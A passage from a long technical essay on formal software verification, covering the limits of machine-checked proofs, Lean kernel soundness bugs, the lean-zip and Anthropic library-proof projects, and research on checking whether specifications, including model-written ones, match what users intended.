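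These figures probably overstate the benefit of an ordinary specification, because the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke, which also showed where to look. Someone who writes a specification without knowing the bug has to think of that rule among many others.

### Parts nobody verified

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested verified and unverified compilers in the same way. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that should behave identically whichever compiler translates them. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they didn't need to know the right answer in advance.

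"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found over three years. Every compiler tested translated some valid programs wrongly, including CompCert at first. CompCert's wrong translations came from its front end, which reads the C code and was then unverified. The researchers found errors in the optimisation stages of every other compiler, but found none of these errors in CompCert's verified optimisation stages. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert's development version had revealed no wrong translations.

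The comparison is good evidence for the value of the proofs, because the same tool had found errors in all the other compilers. But the proofs may not account for the whole difference, since CompCert performed fewer optimisations than the larger compilers and so had fewer opportunities for error.

A proof may cover only a model of the program, not the code itself. The blog post *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, by Category Labs, describes a proof in Rocq about the rules that make sure users of the Monad blockchain can pay their fees. Work on the proof began before the code was written and exposed a design flaw within a few weeks. The team later proved that the C++ function performing the checks was equivalent to the model. The first proof alone could not rule out mistakes in implementing the design.

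There is a gap of this kind in FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system exists as a paper, a protocol in the proof assistant Lean, and running code, and that the team does not promise that the three agree. A slow verifier written in Lean has been proved to accept only what the protocol allows. The fast C++ verifier meant for daily use has agreed with the slow one on every test, so confidence in the fast one rests partly on testing.

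### The trusted base

Csmith also exposed a false assumption beneath CompCert's verified code. The formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the compiler could produce an instruction that the real processor does not have. The assembler, which turns written instructions into machine code, rejected the bad instruction, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program.

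The trusted base always includes the proof checker. In most proof assistants, a small kernel checks every step of a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past such a checker. In July 2026, Lean's developers repaired two faults in its kernel within a week. Each could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows.

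The 22 July release notes (Lean, 2026) play down the earlier fault. To exploit it, an attacker needed to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted. The recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, which uses a tool called comparator, was not vulnerable.

The other fault did affect comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because of an error in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug. The developers published a fix an hour later,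 according to the postmortem skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

A second, independently written checker gives good protection against accidental errors, but less against someone who looks for a flaw in each checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that two versions are unlikely to contain the same bug. But the separately written checker nanoda also accepted Kumar's disproof, even though it did not have Lean's bug. According to Lean's notes of 28 July, Kumar had combined that bug with an unrelated one in nanoda.

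A fault outside the kernel's logic can also make a proof assistant accept an invalid proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a fault in a function that extracts substrings. The kernel's own logic was sound, but all stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault. Machine Logic's blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

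For software, the trusted base extends beyond the proof checker. zoep writes that with a verified compiler, users would need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. They would also need to trust the hardware, the operating system and the runtime, the supporting code that handles things like memory and files while a program runs.

### The lean-zip experiment

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation in Lean of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems concerns the round trip, in which a program compresses data and then restores it. In simplified notation it is:

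decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

It applies to all data smaller than one gigabyte (2³⁰ bytes) and to every compression level, a setting that trades speed for size. This rules out many serious errors, such as losing the last byte of a file. But taken alone, two functions that do nothing also satisfy it:

```
compress(data, level) = data
decompress(data) = data
```

Compressing and then decompressing a file with this pair returns the original, as the theorem requires, but the compressed file is no smaller.

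Adding the condition "the output must be shorter than the input" would make the specification impossible to meet. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, counting the empty one. At least two files would therefore have to share a compressed version, and no decompressor could restore both.

Requiring the output to follow the zlib format would rule out a compressor and decompressor that do nothing. But the format allows uncompressed blocks, so a compressor could still add a few bytes around the data and leave it unchanged. To require useful compression, the specification's author would have to specify a method or set a compression target for the kinds of files people compress.

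The round-trip theorem also does not cover files that lean-zip's own compressor never produces, which include most files an attacker might send. But the project also has proofs about the stages of compression and decompression.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip. kirancodes set a Claude agent to search for bugs, after removing the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up if it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, with tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found four inputs that caused a crash, but they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The search uncovered two bugs.

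- The module that reads ZIP archives had no theorems at all. It takes the size of a compressed file from the archive and requests that much memory without checking that the size is plausible. A 156-byte archive can claim to contain several exabytes, and lean-zip then runs out of memory and crashes. The standard tool `unzip` compares the stated size with the actual file first.
- The Lean runtime, written in C++, could write past the end of a reserved area of memory. To store n bytes it reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest value the computer can represent here, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more into them. This affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

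The arithmetic error in the runtime is the same kind as the one in the binary search. An archive could trigger it because the unverified module passed on the stated size without checking it. A plausibility check there would have stopped such an archive from reaching the bug, but other Lean programs could still have triggered it.

The absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is only weak evidence of the proofs' value, because the Lean language prevents most such errors. The fuzzers also found no memory errors in the archive module's own code, which had no theorems. A fuzzer that looks for crashes will not detect decompression that returns the wrong data, an error the round-trip theorem rules out. The 105.8 million runs therefore tested mostly the language and the runtime. They also do not support a 3/n bound on the failure rate in use, because fuzzers' inputs are not distributed like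 users' inputs.

kirancodes compares the result with Csmith's, since in both cases the bugs lay outside the verified code. The runtime bug is the more serious of the two because it affects any Lean program that lets an outsider choose how many bytes to read, whatever its authors have proved about it.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs of a much weaker property for far more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on widely used libraries.

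The researchers based each library's specification on its fuzz tests. A fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library, which should not crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned this expectation into the statement that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a check that programmers have put into the code.

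Over a few weeks, Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a negligible share of them. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to the journalist Tom Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, which is about 900 times the 200,000 lines that zoep reports for seL4.

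The attempt to prove these statements exposed bugs that fuzzing had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* puts the number in the hundreds. In one decompressor, a counter could fall below zero and cause the program to write outside its memory. An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, with more than 2 GB of memory in use, and a fuzzer would rarely try anything so large. Other bugs included a vulnerability in the XML parser libexpat, an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of file operations, and a logic error that let users bypass a download limit. Claude repaired bugs and then proved the property for the repaired code, which does not protect anyone still running the old version.

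A library that ignored its input and exited immediately would also satisfy the no-crash property. It is the same implicit oracle that fuzzers use, so proving it doesn't rule out wrong answers either. Assertions can strengthen it. If a compression library's fuzz test compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, a proof that the assertion never fails also shows that decompressing the data recovers the original.

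Because the proofs are about the compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, whose mistakes would appear in the code being checked. But the proofs rely on models of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They cover only statically linked programs, which contain all the library code they need, running a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. They do not apply to the compiled code on most phones and servers, which have other kinds of processor. The entry points may also leave parts of a library unused. Anthropic acknowledges that the proofs do not make the libraries free of bugs, and it has published some of the proofs for others to examine, together with components that the proofs assume to be correct.

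### What a program proof can establish

Computer scientists were already disagreeing in the 1970s about whether proofs about programs deserved confidence. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, simplify it and use the result in their own work, finding errors along the way. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and tedious, so users would have to trust the machine that printed "VERIFIED". They also doubted that anyone could produce simple, stable specifications for large systems.

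Machine-checked proofs have weakened the part of the argument about reading. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read. Hindustan Times reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. In TPR's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that he did not yet understand the proof but thought it would very likely satisfy him too.

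People still have to read the statement that the machine checked. Generations of mathematicians have studied the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, while a program's specification may be a month old and have had two readers. De Millo and colleagues' concern therefore applies more strongly to specifications than to proofs. The checkers are also still subject to a social process. Two of them accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and the faults were repaired because people doubted the result and investigated.

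Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, rejected the argument from social processes because agreement among mathematicians does not make a proof valid. His own objection to program verification was that "program" has two meanings. It can mean an algorithm, which is an abstract object, and a proof can establish what it does. It can also mean a physical process running on a computer, and only observation can establish how that behaves. A proof about a running program therefore depends on the assumption that the machine matches its description. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

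A program that satisfies its specification on the machine as described can still fail on the real one, because hardware sometimes departs from its description. Ordinary program proofs assume that memory keeps a value until the program changes it. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that in most of the memory modules they tested, repeatedly accessing one row of cells could change bits in neighbouring rows. In 2015, security researchers at Google demonstrated that a program could use this effect, called Rowhammer, to take control of a computer.

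Fetzer's article provoked angry letters. Ten computer scientists, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, protested that nobody in the field made the claim he attacked, since researchers knew that their proofs concerned models. The logician Jon Barwise compared the problem to using mathematics in any science. Engineers, for example, calculate the load on a bridge from a model of steel, and the calculation is useful even though it cannot guarantee the quality of a particular beam.

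The replies limit the importance of Fetzer's main point but do not refute it. A proof that depends on assumptions still reduces what people have to check by other means. Researchers can also replace some assumptions with proofs, as CompCert does for much of the compiler, but not all of them, because someone still has to compare the lowest-level description of the hardware with the hardware itself.

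Dobson and Randell (1989), in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality*, thought that specialists understood these limits but the public did not. The problem seems to persist, since kirancodes introduces lean-zip as "verified as correct end to end" although the module that opens a user's ZIP file had no theorems.

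## Checking a specification against what was meant

No proof can establish that a specification matches the intent behind it. Lahiri concludes that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. Every method of checking one therefore needs information from a person at some point, and the methods differ mainly in what that person has to do.

### Reading the specification

The simplest method is to show people the specification and ask whether it is right. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well this works with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a postcondition written by a language model, and judged whether the postcondition described the function correctly. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions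 but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, and more experienced programmers did no better.

"Correct" in this study means only that the postcondition never rejects a right result, so a correct postcondition can still be too weak. One function returns the values that two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. Its correct postcondition requires the result to be in order, without repeats, and to contain only values found in both lists. This also accepts an empty result for any two lists, but 92% of the programmers who saw it judged it correct. The incorrect postcondition rejects the right result if a shared value occurs twice in the first list, as in 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, which only 10% of programmers noticed.

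Programmers who caught an incorrect postcondition spent an average of 123 seconds on it, and those who missed the fault spent an average of 97 seconds. They were judging somebody else's function, and people may do better when they know what they want.

Many specifications of hardware and control systems use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, such as "every request is eventually granted". Experiments in *STL* (2023) suggest that these formulas are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how well they understand them. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that a verification tool applies the formula as written, so a user who has misunderstood it gets no warning.

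### Known results and altered results

A user can supply a few inputs with their correct outputs instead of judging a formula. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses such examples to test a specification before anyone has written the program. The specification should accept each correct output. A tool then alters the outputs, for instance by dropping an item from a list or inserting a random one, and calculates the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. A low share suggests that the specification is too weak.

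Suppose a user wants a function that finds the common elements of two lists, so that 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 give 2, 3. A weak specification requires that every value in the result is in both lists and that the result has no repeats. A stronger one also requires that every value the lists share is in the result.

| Result | Weak version | "If and only if" version |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (expected) | Accepts | Accepts |
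| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2, 3, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 3, 2 | Accepts | Accepts |

The weak version rejects two of the five altered results between the first row and the last, a score of 0.4, and the stronger version rejects all five. Whether 3, 2 belongs among the altered results depends on the user. Both versions are too weak for someone who wants the order of the first list preserved, but the stronger one is enough for someone who doesn't care about order. The task in Kaufman and Murali's study requires the result in order, whereas the task Lahiri used allows any order. If a tool counted 3, 2 as wrong, the stronger version would score five out of six even for a user who didn't care about order.

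The score also depends on how the tool alters the results. The weak version catches added values but not missing ones, so it would score 1 if the tool only added values and 0 if the tool only removed them. The weak version scored 0.6 in Lahiri's evaluation, which used other lists.

GPT-4 had written that weak version, and human reviewers had labelled it strong. It came from a collection of 153 Dafny specifications. Lahiri's scores agreed with the reviewers' labels in most of the cases the tool could check, but at least two other specifications labelled strong were also too weak. One was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. That specification required only that the result be no smaller than any difference, so it would accept a million as the answer for the list 1, 2, 3.

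The collection also included the request to remove duplicates. GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each repeated number, but the expected outputs left out repeated numbers entirely, so the check failed. The examples could settle the ambiguity because whoever wrote them had already decided what the request meant. In three other cases, the specification was right and the check failed because of errors in the examples, such as 25 entered as the cube of 5. A failed check shows that a specification and an example conflict, but a person has to work out which one is wrong.

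Lahiri's tool could check only 64 of the 153 specifications. Some of the others failed because the tool could not read the files properly, but some were hard to check even on one example. A formula may contain "for every number" or "there is a number", which a computer cannot always evaluate by running it, so Lahiri uses Dafny's verifier to try to prove that the output satisfies the formula. To confirm that 97 is prime, the verifier has to check every possible divisor up to 96, and it may fail without help.

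The verifier can also fail to prove a true statement, and the tool would then wrongly count an altered output as rejected. Lahiri expects this to be rare because the tool alters an output only after the verifier has completed a nearly identical proof for the correct output.

Each task had only three examples, so a specification that is wrong for other kinds of input could still get a perfect score. Lahiri adds in a later article that the altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and language models make, and random changes may not.

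When a verified program already exists, a tool can check the specification by altering the program instead of its outputs. This is mutation testing with the specification in place of the test suite. If an altered program still meets the specification, the specification does not constrain the behaviour that changed. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2024) presents FAST, a tool that finds these gaps and then uses the project's tests to infer whether each gap is deliberate. If an altered program meets the specification but fails a test, that is a sign that the specification omits something somebody wanted.

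FAST helped confirm 13 blind spots in the specification of one open-source project and 21 in another, although both projects use formal verification. Such gaps therefore occur in practice, but the counts don't measure how many could harm a user. The tests also can't help judge a gap if the people who wrote them overlooked the same behaviour.

### Vacuous passes

A printer controller that never receives a request satisfies the specification "every request is granted". Such a vacuous pass can hide a serious mistake. Engineers who verify a hardware design usually also have to model its surroundings, and an error in that model might prevent requests from ever arriving. A controller that ignores every request would then pass.

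Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment.

To detect a vacuous pass, a tool can make part of the specification impossible to satisfy and check it again. For the printer, it would check "every request is followed by something impossible". If this also passes, there are no requests. If it fails, the tool can show the engineer a run that contains a request, and the engineer can see whether the controller responds as intended. *Timed vacuity* reports that most industrial model checkers (tools that examine all the states a system can reach) now include some form of vacuity detection. The paper extends the idea to time limits, which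 also may not affect whether a specification passes.

Ben-David, Copty and colleagues later noted in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard all the vacuous passes they find as problems, which counts against Beer's claim that a vacuous pass always indicates one. For example, a rule about colour cartridges would pass vacuously on a black-and-white printer, and nothing would need to change. Some definitions of vacuity also take a long time to check, so an engineer may wait for a warning that turns out not to matter.

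One requirement can make another vacuous even before a program exists to check. Suppose a printer must store any request that arrives during cleaning, but another requirement is that no request may arrive during cleaning. The first requirement then never applies. A tool can find this conflict, but only the people who wrote the requirements can decide which one they meant.

Vacuity detection does not find a specification that applies but requires too little. A controller that grants every request at once, so that two documents come out mixed together, satisfies "every request is granted" non-vacuously. Likewise, an empty result satisfies the weak specification for common elements vacuously, because it contains no values to constrain, but the result 2, which is also wrong, satisfies it non-vacuously.

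### Asking about inputs on which programs disagree

A user who cannot think of revealing examples may still be able to answer questions about them. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, present TiCoder, a system that chooses such questions by comparing several programs written for the same request. It works as follows:

1. The user describes a function, and a language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. Each test proposes an output for one input.
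2. TiCoder runs all the tests on all the candidates. It scores each test by dividing the number of candidates in the smaller group, whether they passed or failed, by the number in the larger group. It then shows the user the test with the highest score.
3. The user answers that the proposed output is right, that it is wrong, or that the function need not handle this input. In a second version of the system, a user who answers "wrong" can also give the right output.
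4. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and chooses another test from those that remain.

If the task is to find the common elements of two lists, TiCoder might show the user a test in which 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2. If the user rejects the test, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. The scoring favours tests that split the candidates evenly, because either answer then removes many of them. If 100 candidates split 50–50, either answer removes 50, but if they split 99–1, the answer may remove only one. At the end, the user has a ranked list of programs and a set of approved tests, which form a partial specification.

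Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers, nine of them academics. Each task was to find the one correct program among five. Participants were right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time when they answered yes-or-no questions first. When they had to supply the outputs themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40%.

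This evidence is early, since each percentage rests on at most 15 judgements of short functions. The researchers also chose questions whose right answers would remove one or two of the faulty programs, which left participants with fewer programs to compare. The study suggests that answering good questions helps people choose a program, but it did not test how often TiCoder would find such questions in everyday work.

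Kaufman and Murali's later study is larger, but it tested people's judgement of formulas rather than their answers to questions about single inputs. It still offers some indirect support for using examples. In a follow-up, ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they thought a postcondition was wrong, they worked through a specific input and output that it would reject, usually to confirm an existing suspicion.

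Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on two larger sets of tasks, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one set, GPT-4-32k, an older model, wrote a correct program 67% of the time. With TiCoder, the top-ranked program was correct 82% of the time after one question and 84% after five. More questions could not have helped much, because the model's 100 candidates included a correct program for only 87% of the tasks.

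Real users make mistakes. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, every participant who saw the proposed answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply their own answer gave 3. A wrong answer like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip questions.

Proposing an answer may have helped here because the answer was right, and people might also agree with a plausible wrong one. But in another task the proposed outputs were wrong, and every participant who saw them noticed.

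TiCoder is least useful when all the candidates make the same mistake. A test that every candidate passes, or every candidate fails, scores zero, so the user is unlikely to see it. If none of the candidates for a web service checks that the person deleting an account is an administrator, they will all behave alike when a non-administrator tries to delete one, so TiCoder probably won't show the user a test for this case, even though it is the most important one.

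### Translating the specification back into prose

A language model can also translate a specification into ordinary language, so that the user can compare the translation with the original request. This is easier for users than reading formulas, but they then depend on the translation being accurate.

In Kaufman and Murali's study, many of the postconditions came with an English comment, and the researchers varied how accurately it described the formula. Overall, comments did not make the programmers' judgements more accurate, and even exact comments brought no significant improvement. Comments that left out one of the formula's conditions led to worse judgements than exact ones, yet they raised the programmers' average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment.

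The programmers could see the formula and the code as well as the comment, so the study doesn't show how people would do with a translation alone. But they could still misread it, as the common-elements function illustrates. The exact comment on that function's correct postcondition begins by requiring that all elements in the result be present in both lists. A reader can easily take this to mean that the result contains all the shared elements, which the formula does not require.

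A translator may also inadvertently hide a fault by describing what the user meant rather than what the formula states. Given the same formula, a language model might write "returns the elements that the two lists share", which is what the user asked for. The user would approve the sentence, even though the formula still accepts an empty list. One precaution is to give the translator only the formula, without the original request or a telling name like `common`, so that it has less information from which to guess the user's intent.

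### Comparing two specifications

If two people or two language models write specifications from the same request without seeing each other's work, a tool can search for a result that one accepts and the other rejects. For example, given the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the weak specification for common elements accepts an empty list and the strong one rejects it. The user then has to decide whether an empty list is acceptable here, which is much easier than judging either formula.

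Lahiri considered scoring specifications by whether they are equivalent to a trusted one, but decided this was too strict. A specification that accepts every program would get the same score as one that lacks a single condition. This is less of a problem when reviewing a specification than when ranking several, because a reviewer needs to know where the two specifications differ, not a score. Finding a difference can still be difficult, because the tool has to reason about the same kinds of formula that Lahiri's verifier could not handle. Lahiri's later article lists cross-checking between code, documentation and formal annotations among the techniques that still need research.

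Agreement between two specifications is good evidence only if their authors would probably have made different mistakes. Two copies of the same language model may misread a request in the same way. Even authors who think very differently work from the same request, so both may leave out whatever it doesn't mention.

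## Specifications written by language models

A language model can turn a request in ordinary language into a formal specification within seconds, and then write the code and attempt the proof as well. The request may then be the only part that a person writes. Suppose a shop asks for a program that refunds customers who return goods within 30 days. The work goes through four steps:

1. The request. The shop means 30 days from delivery, but it doesn't mention delivery.
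2. The specification. A model writes the postcondition that the program grants a refund exactly when at most 30 days have passed since the order.
3. The code. A model writes a program to meet the postcondition.
4. The check. A verifier tries to prove that the program meets the postcondition, or a tool runs tests that a model has derived from it.

A customer orders a kettle on 1 March, receives it on 10 March and returns it on 5 April, 26 days after delivery but 35 days after the order, so the program rejects the refund. The proof still succeeds because the program satisfies the postcondition.

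The check compares the code with the postcondition, so it can expose a mistake in step 3, such as code that allows 31 days, but not a misreading in step 2, because the postcondition itself would then be wrong and the code would match it. Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries largely avoided this risk by taking their specifications from existing fuzz tests, but the proofs establish a much weaker property.

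### Specification files in ordinary language

Many programmers use a less formal version of this process, in which the specification is a text file. GitHub's Spec Kit, released in September 2025, has a coding agent turn a description of the software into a technical plan, then a list of tasks, then code. Amazon's programming environment Kiro also produces files of requirements, designs and tasks. Its requirements follow a fixed pattern, as in "WHEN a customer returns goods within 30 days THE SYSTEM SHALL refund the price".

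The pattern separates the trigger from the response, but the sentence still doesn't specify when the 30 days begin. Type checkers and provers can't find this gap because the file isn't written in a notation with an exact meaning. A second model can review the file, but its review is another interpretation. Kiro can also derive property-based tests from requirements, but a model translates them, so the tests may repeat the misreading. Under Spec Kit's template, the model is supposed to mark unclear points instead of guessing, but it can mark only those it notices.

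Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) rejects the view, held by some programmers, that such files are the new source code and the model is the new compiler. A compiler's job is to preserve the meaning of the code it translates, and a language model does not guarantee this. The article also stresses that compilers are deterministic, but this matters less, because a model that always produced the same program from the same file could still produce the wrong one every time. Compilers have bugs too, as Csmith showed, but the definition of C determines which translations are wrong, whereas English has no definition that settles what "within 30 days" means.

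Prose files can still be useful. *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, describes how Anthropic develops its coding agent Claude Code. One kind of file describes the project, and in another the people responsible for a piece of code explain what reviewers should look for. Claude writes about 90% of the code and reviews every change against the rest of the code and its stated purpose. Low-risk changes need no human approval.

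Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40%. The team also relies on type checks, tests and gradual releases, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the prose files. They come from Anthropic's account of its own product, and the share of reversed changes leaves out any problems nobody noticed.

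### What "verified" can mean

A formal specification at least gives a tool something exact to check. But when a pipeline reports that a program is "verified", the proof may establish very little about it. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, divide the claim into three questions:

- Does the verifier accept the program?
- Does the program's postcondition refer to the specification? The pipelines they studied can keep the two in separate files, so a model may write a good specification and then never use it.
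- Does the specification express what the user wanted?

They illustrate the difference with a program that should return the largest number in a list. In one version, the specification file defines "largest" correctly, but the program has no postcondition, so the verifier accepts it without checking the result. In another, the postcondition refers to the specification, but the specification accepts any non-negative number, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

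The researchers wrote a tool that checks, in under ten milliseconds, whether at least one postcondition refers to a definition from the specification file. They applied it to a pipeline published by Li and colleagues in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and another tool translates it into Python. They rebuilt this pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each problem in three collections of programming tasks. HumanEval, the smallest, has 164 short problems.

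| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny mainly showed that the program was well formed and would finish.

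The pipeline's prompt contained no request for postconditions. Its example listed expected results for particular inputs. Dafny assumes such results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people report the results, not the pipeline. The table doesn't measure how often Claude would write a useful postcondition if asked for one.

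A postcondition without a reference isn't necessarily vacuous. A programmer can write "the result is twice the input" directly in the program file, and the function may need no other specification. A postcondition with a reference can also be vacuous, because the definition it refers to may always be true. The 94.7% without any postcondition is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the 1.9% with a reference.

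The verifier's acceptance was weak evidence that a program was correct. In the same experiment, it accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 HumanEval programs, but only 1,270 of the 1,640 passed an extended set of tests. At least 355 of the accepted programs, or 22%, therefore failed those tests.

The researchers also tested their own pipeline, VCG, which does call for a separate specification. An early audit found that about 27% of the components Dafny accepted did not refer to that specification, although the researchers would need the original records to confirm the figure. VCG now rejects such components. It fully verified 1,080 of 2,080 attempts on one collection of Rust tasks and 1,545 of 6,870 on another.

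Even so, 124 of the verified programs in the first collection (11.5%) and 229 in the second (14.8%) failed hidden tests, which the pipeline could not see. Possible causes are a specification that doesn't match the task, or an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that runs the tests or in the tests themselves. Vempaty and colleagues did not determine how many failures each one caused.

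A program can also pass the tests while its specification is poor. In the larger Rust collection, 1,316 programs passed both verification and the hidden tests. Only 535 of these (41%) also passed every check of their specifications, such as whether the postcondition accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones. The others may work now, but someone who later changes one cannot rely on its specification to expose a mistake.

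All of these results come from a single model, and they don't show that writing postconditions improves code. In the rebuilt pipeline, HumanEval programs with a postcondition passed the basic tests less often than those without one (80% against 94%). This doesn't show that postconditions do harm, because the model may have written more of them for harder problems.

### How well the specifications describe the program

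One earlier way to judge a specification was to count the real bugs it would catch. In 2024, Madeline Endres and colleagues had language models write postconditions from descriptions of Java functions in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real projects. The postconditions caught about one bug in eight. Models have improved greatly since then, and later studies also examine how much behaviour a specification leaves unspecified.

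In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications of Java functions. Language models wrote all but 749, which came from older automatic tools. Of the full set, 22.7% had no postcondition. In 5.6%, the original code had been changed, in ways that ranged from a renamed class to a different function body. Only 35.6% of the specifications both accepted most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

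One of the functions swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The model's postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so "a" could become "Q". Its precondition also excluded characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly. Both faults make the specification weaker, and fixing them requires a stricter postcondition and a looser precondition.

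The share without a postcondition depended heavily on the prompt. It was 2.6% for one family of prompts and more than a third for two others. Five of the six models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones might do better. When Misu and colleagues gave coding agents separate scores for the precondition and the postcondition, the agents wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, as measured on tests they had not seen. The problem therefore seems to come at least partly from what people ask models to produce and what feedback they give them.

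A low score can also reflect the difficulty of proving things about a specification. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems. To pass, a specification needed a proof that it accepted the right output for every test input. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced 128 specifications that Rocq could read, and 46 of these passed, or 28% of the 164 problems.

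But experts had also written and reviewed a specification for each problem, and the same model completed the proofs for only 50 of these, or 30%. A failure could mean that the specification was wrong or that the model couldn't find the proof. Yang and colleagues conclude that a successful proof is reliable evidence, while a failed one is ambiguous.

All 46 specifications also passed a check against wrong outputs. That check was less demanding, because the researchers attempted a proof only if the model first judged that the specification accepted the wrong output. They also gave the models a correct program with each description, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would misunderstand a description given without a program, and even weaker evidence of what happens when the program is wrong.

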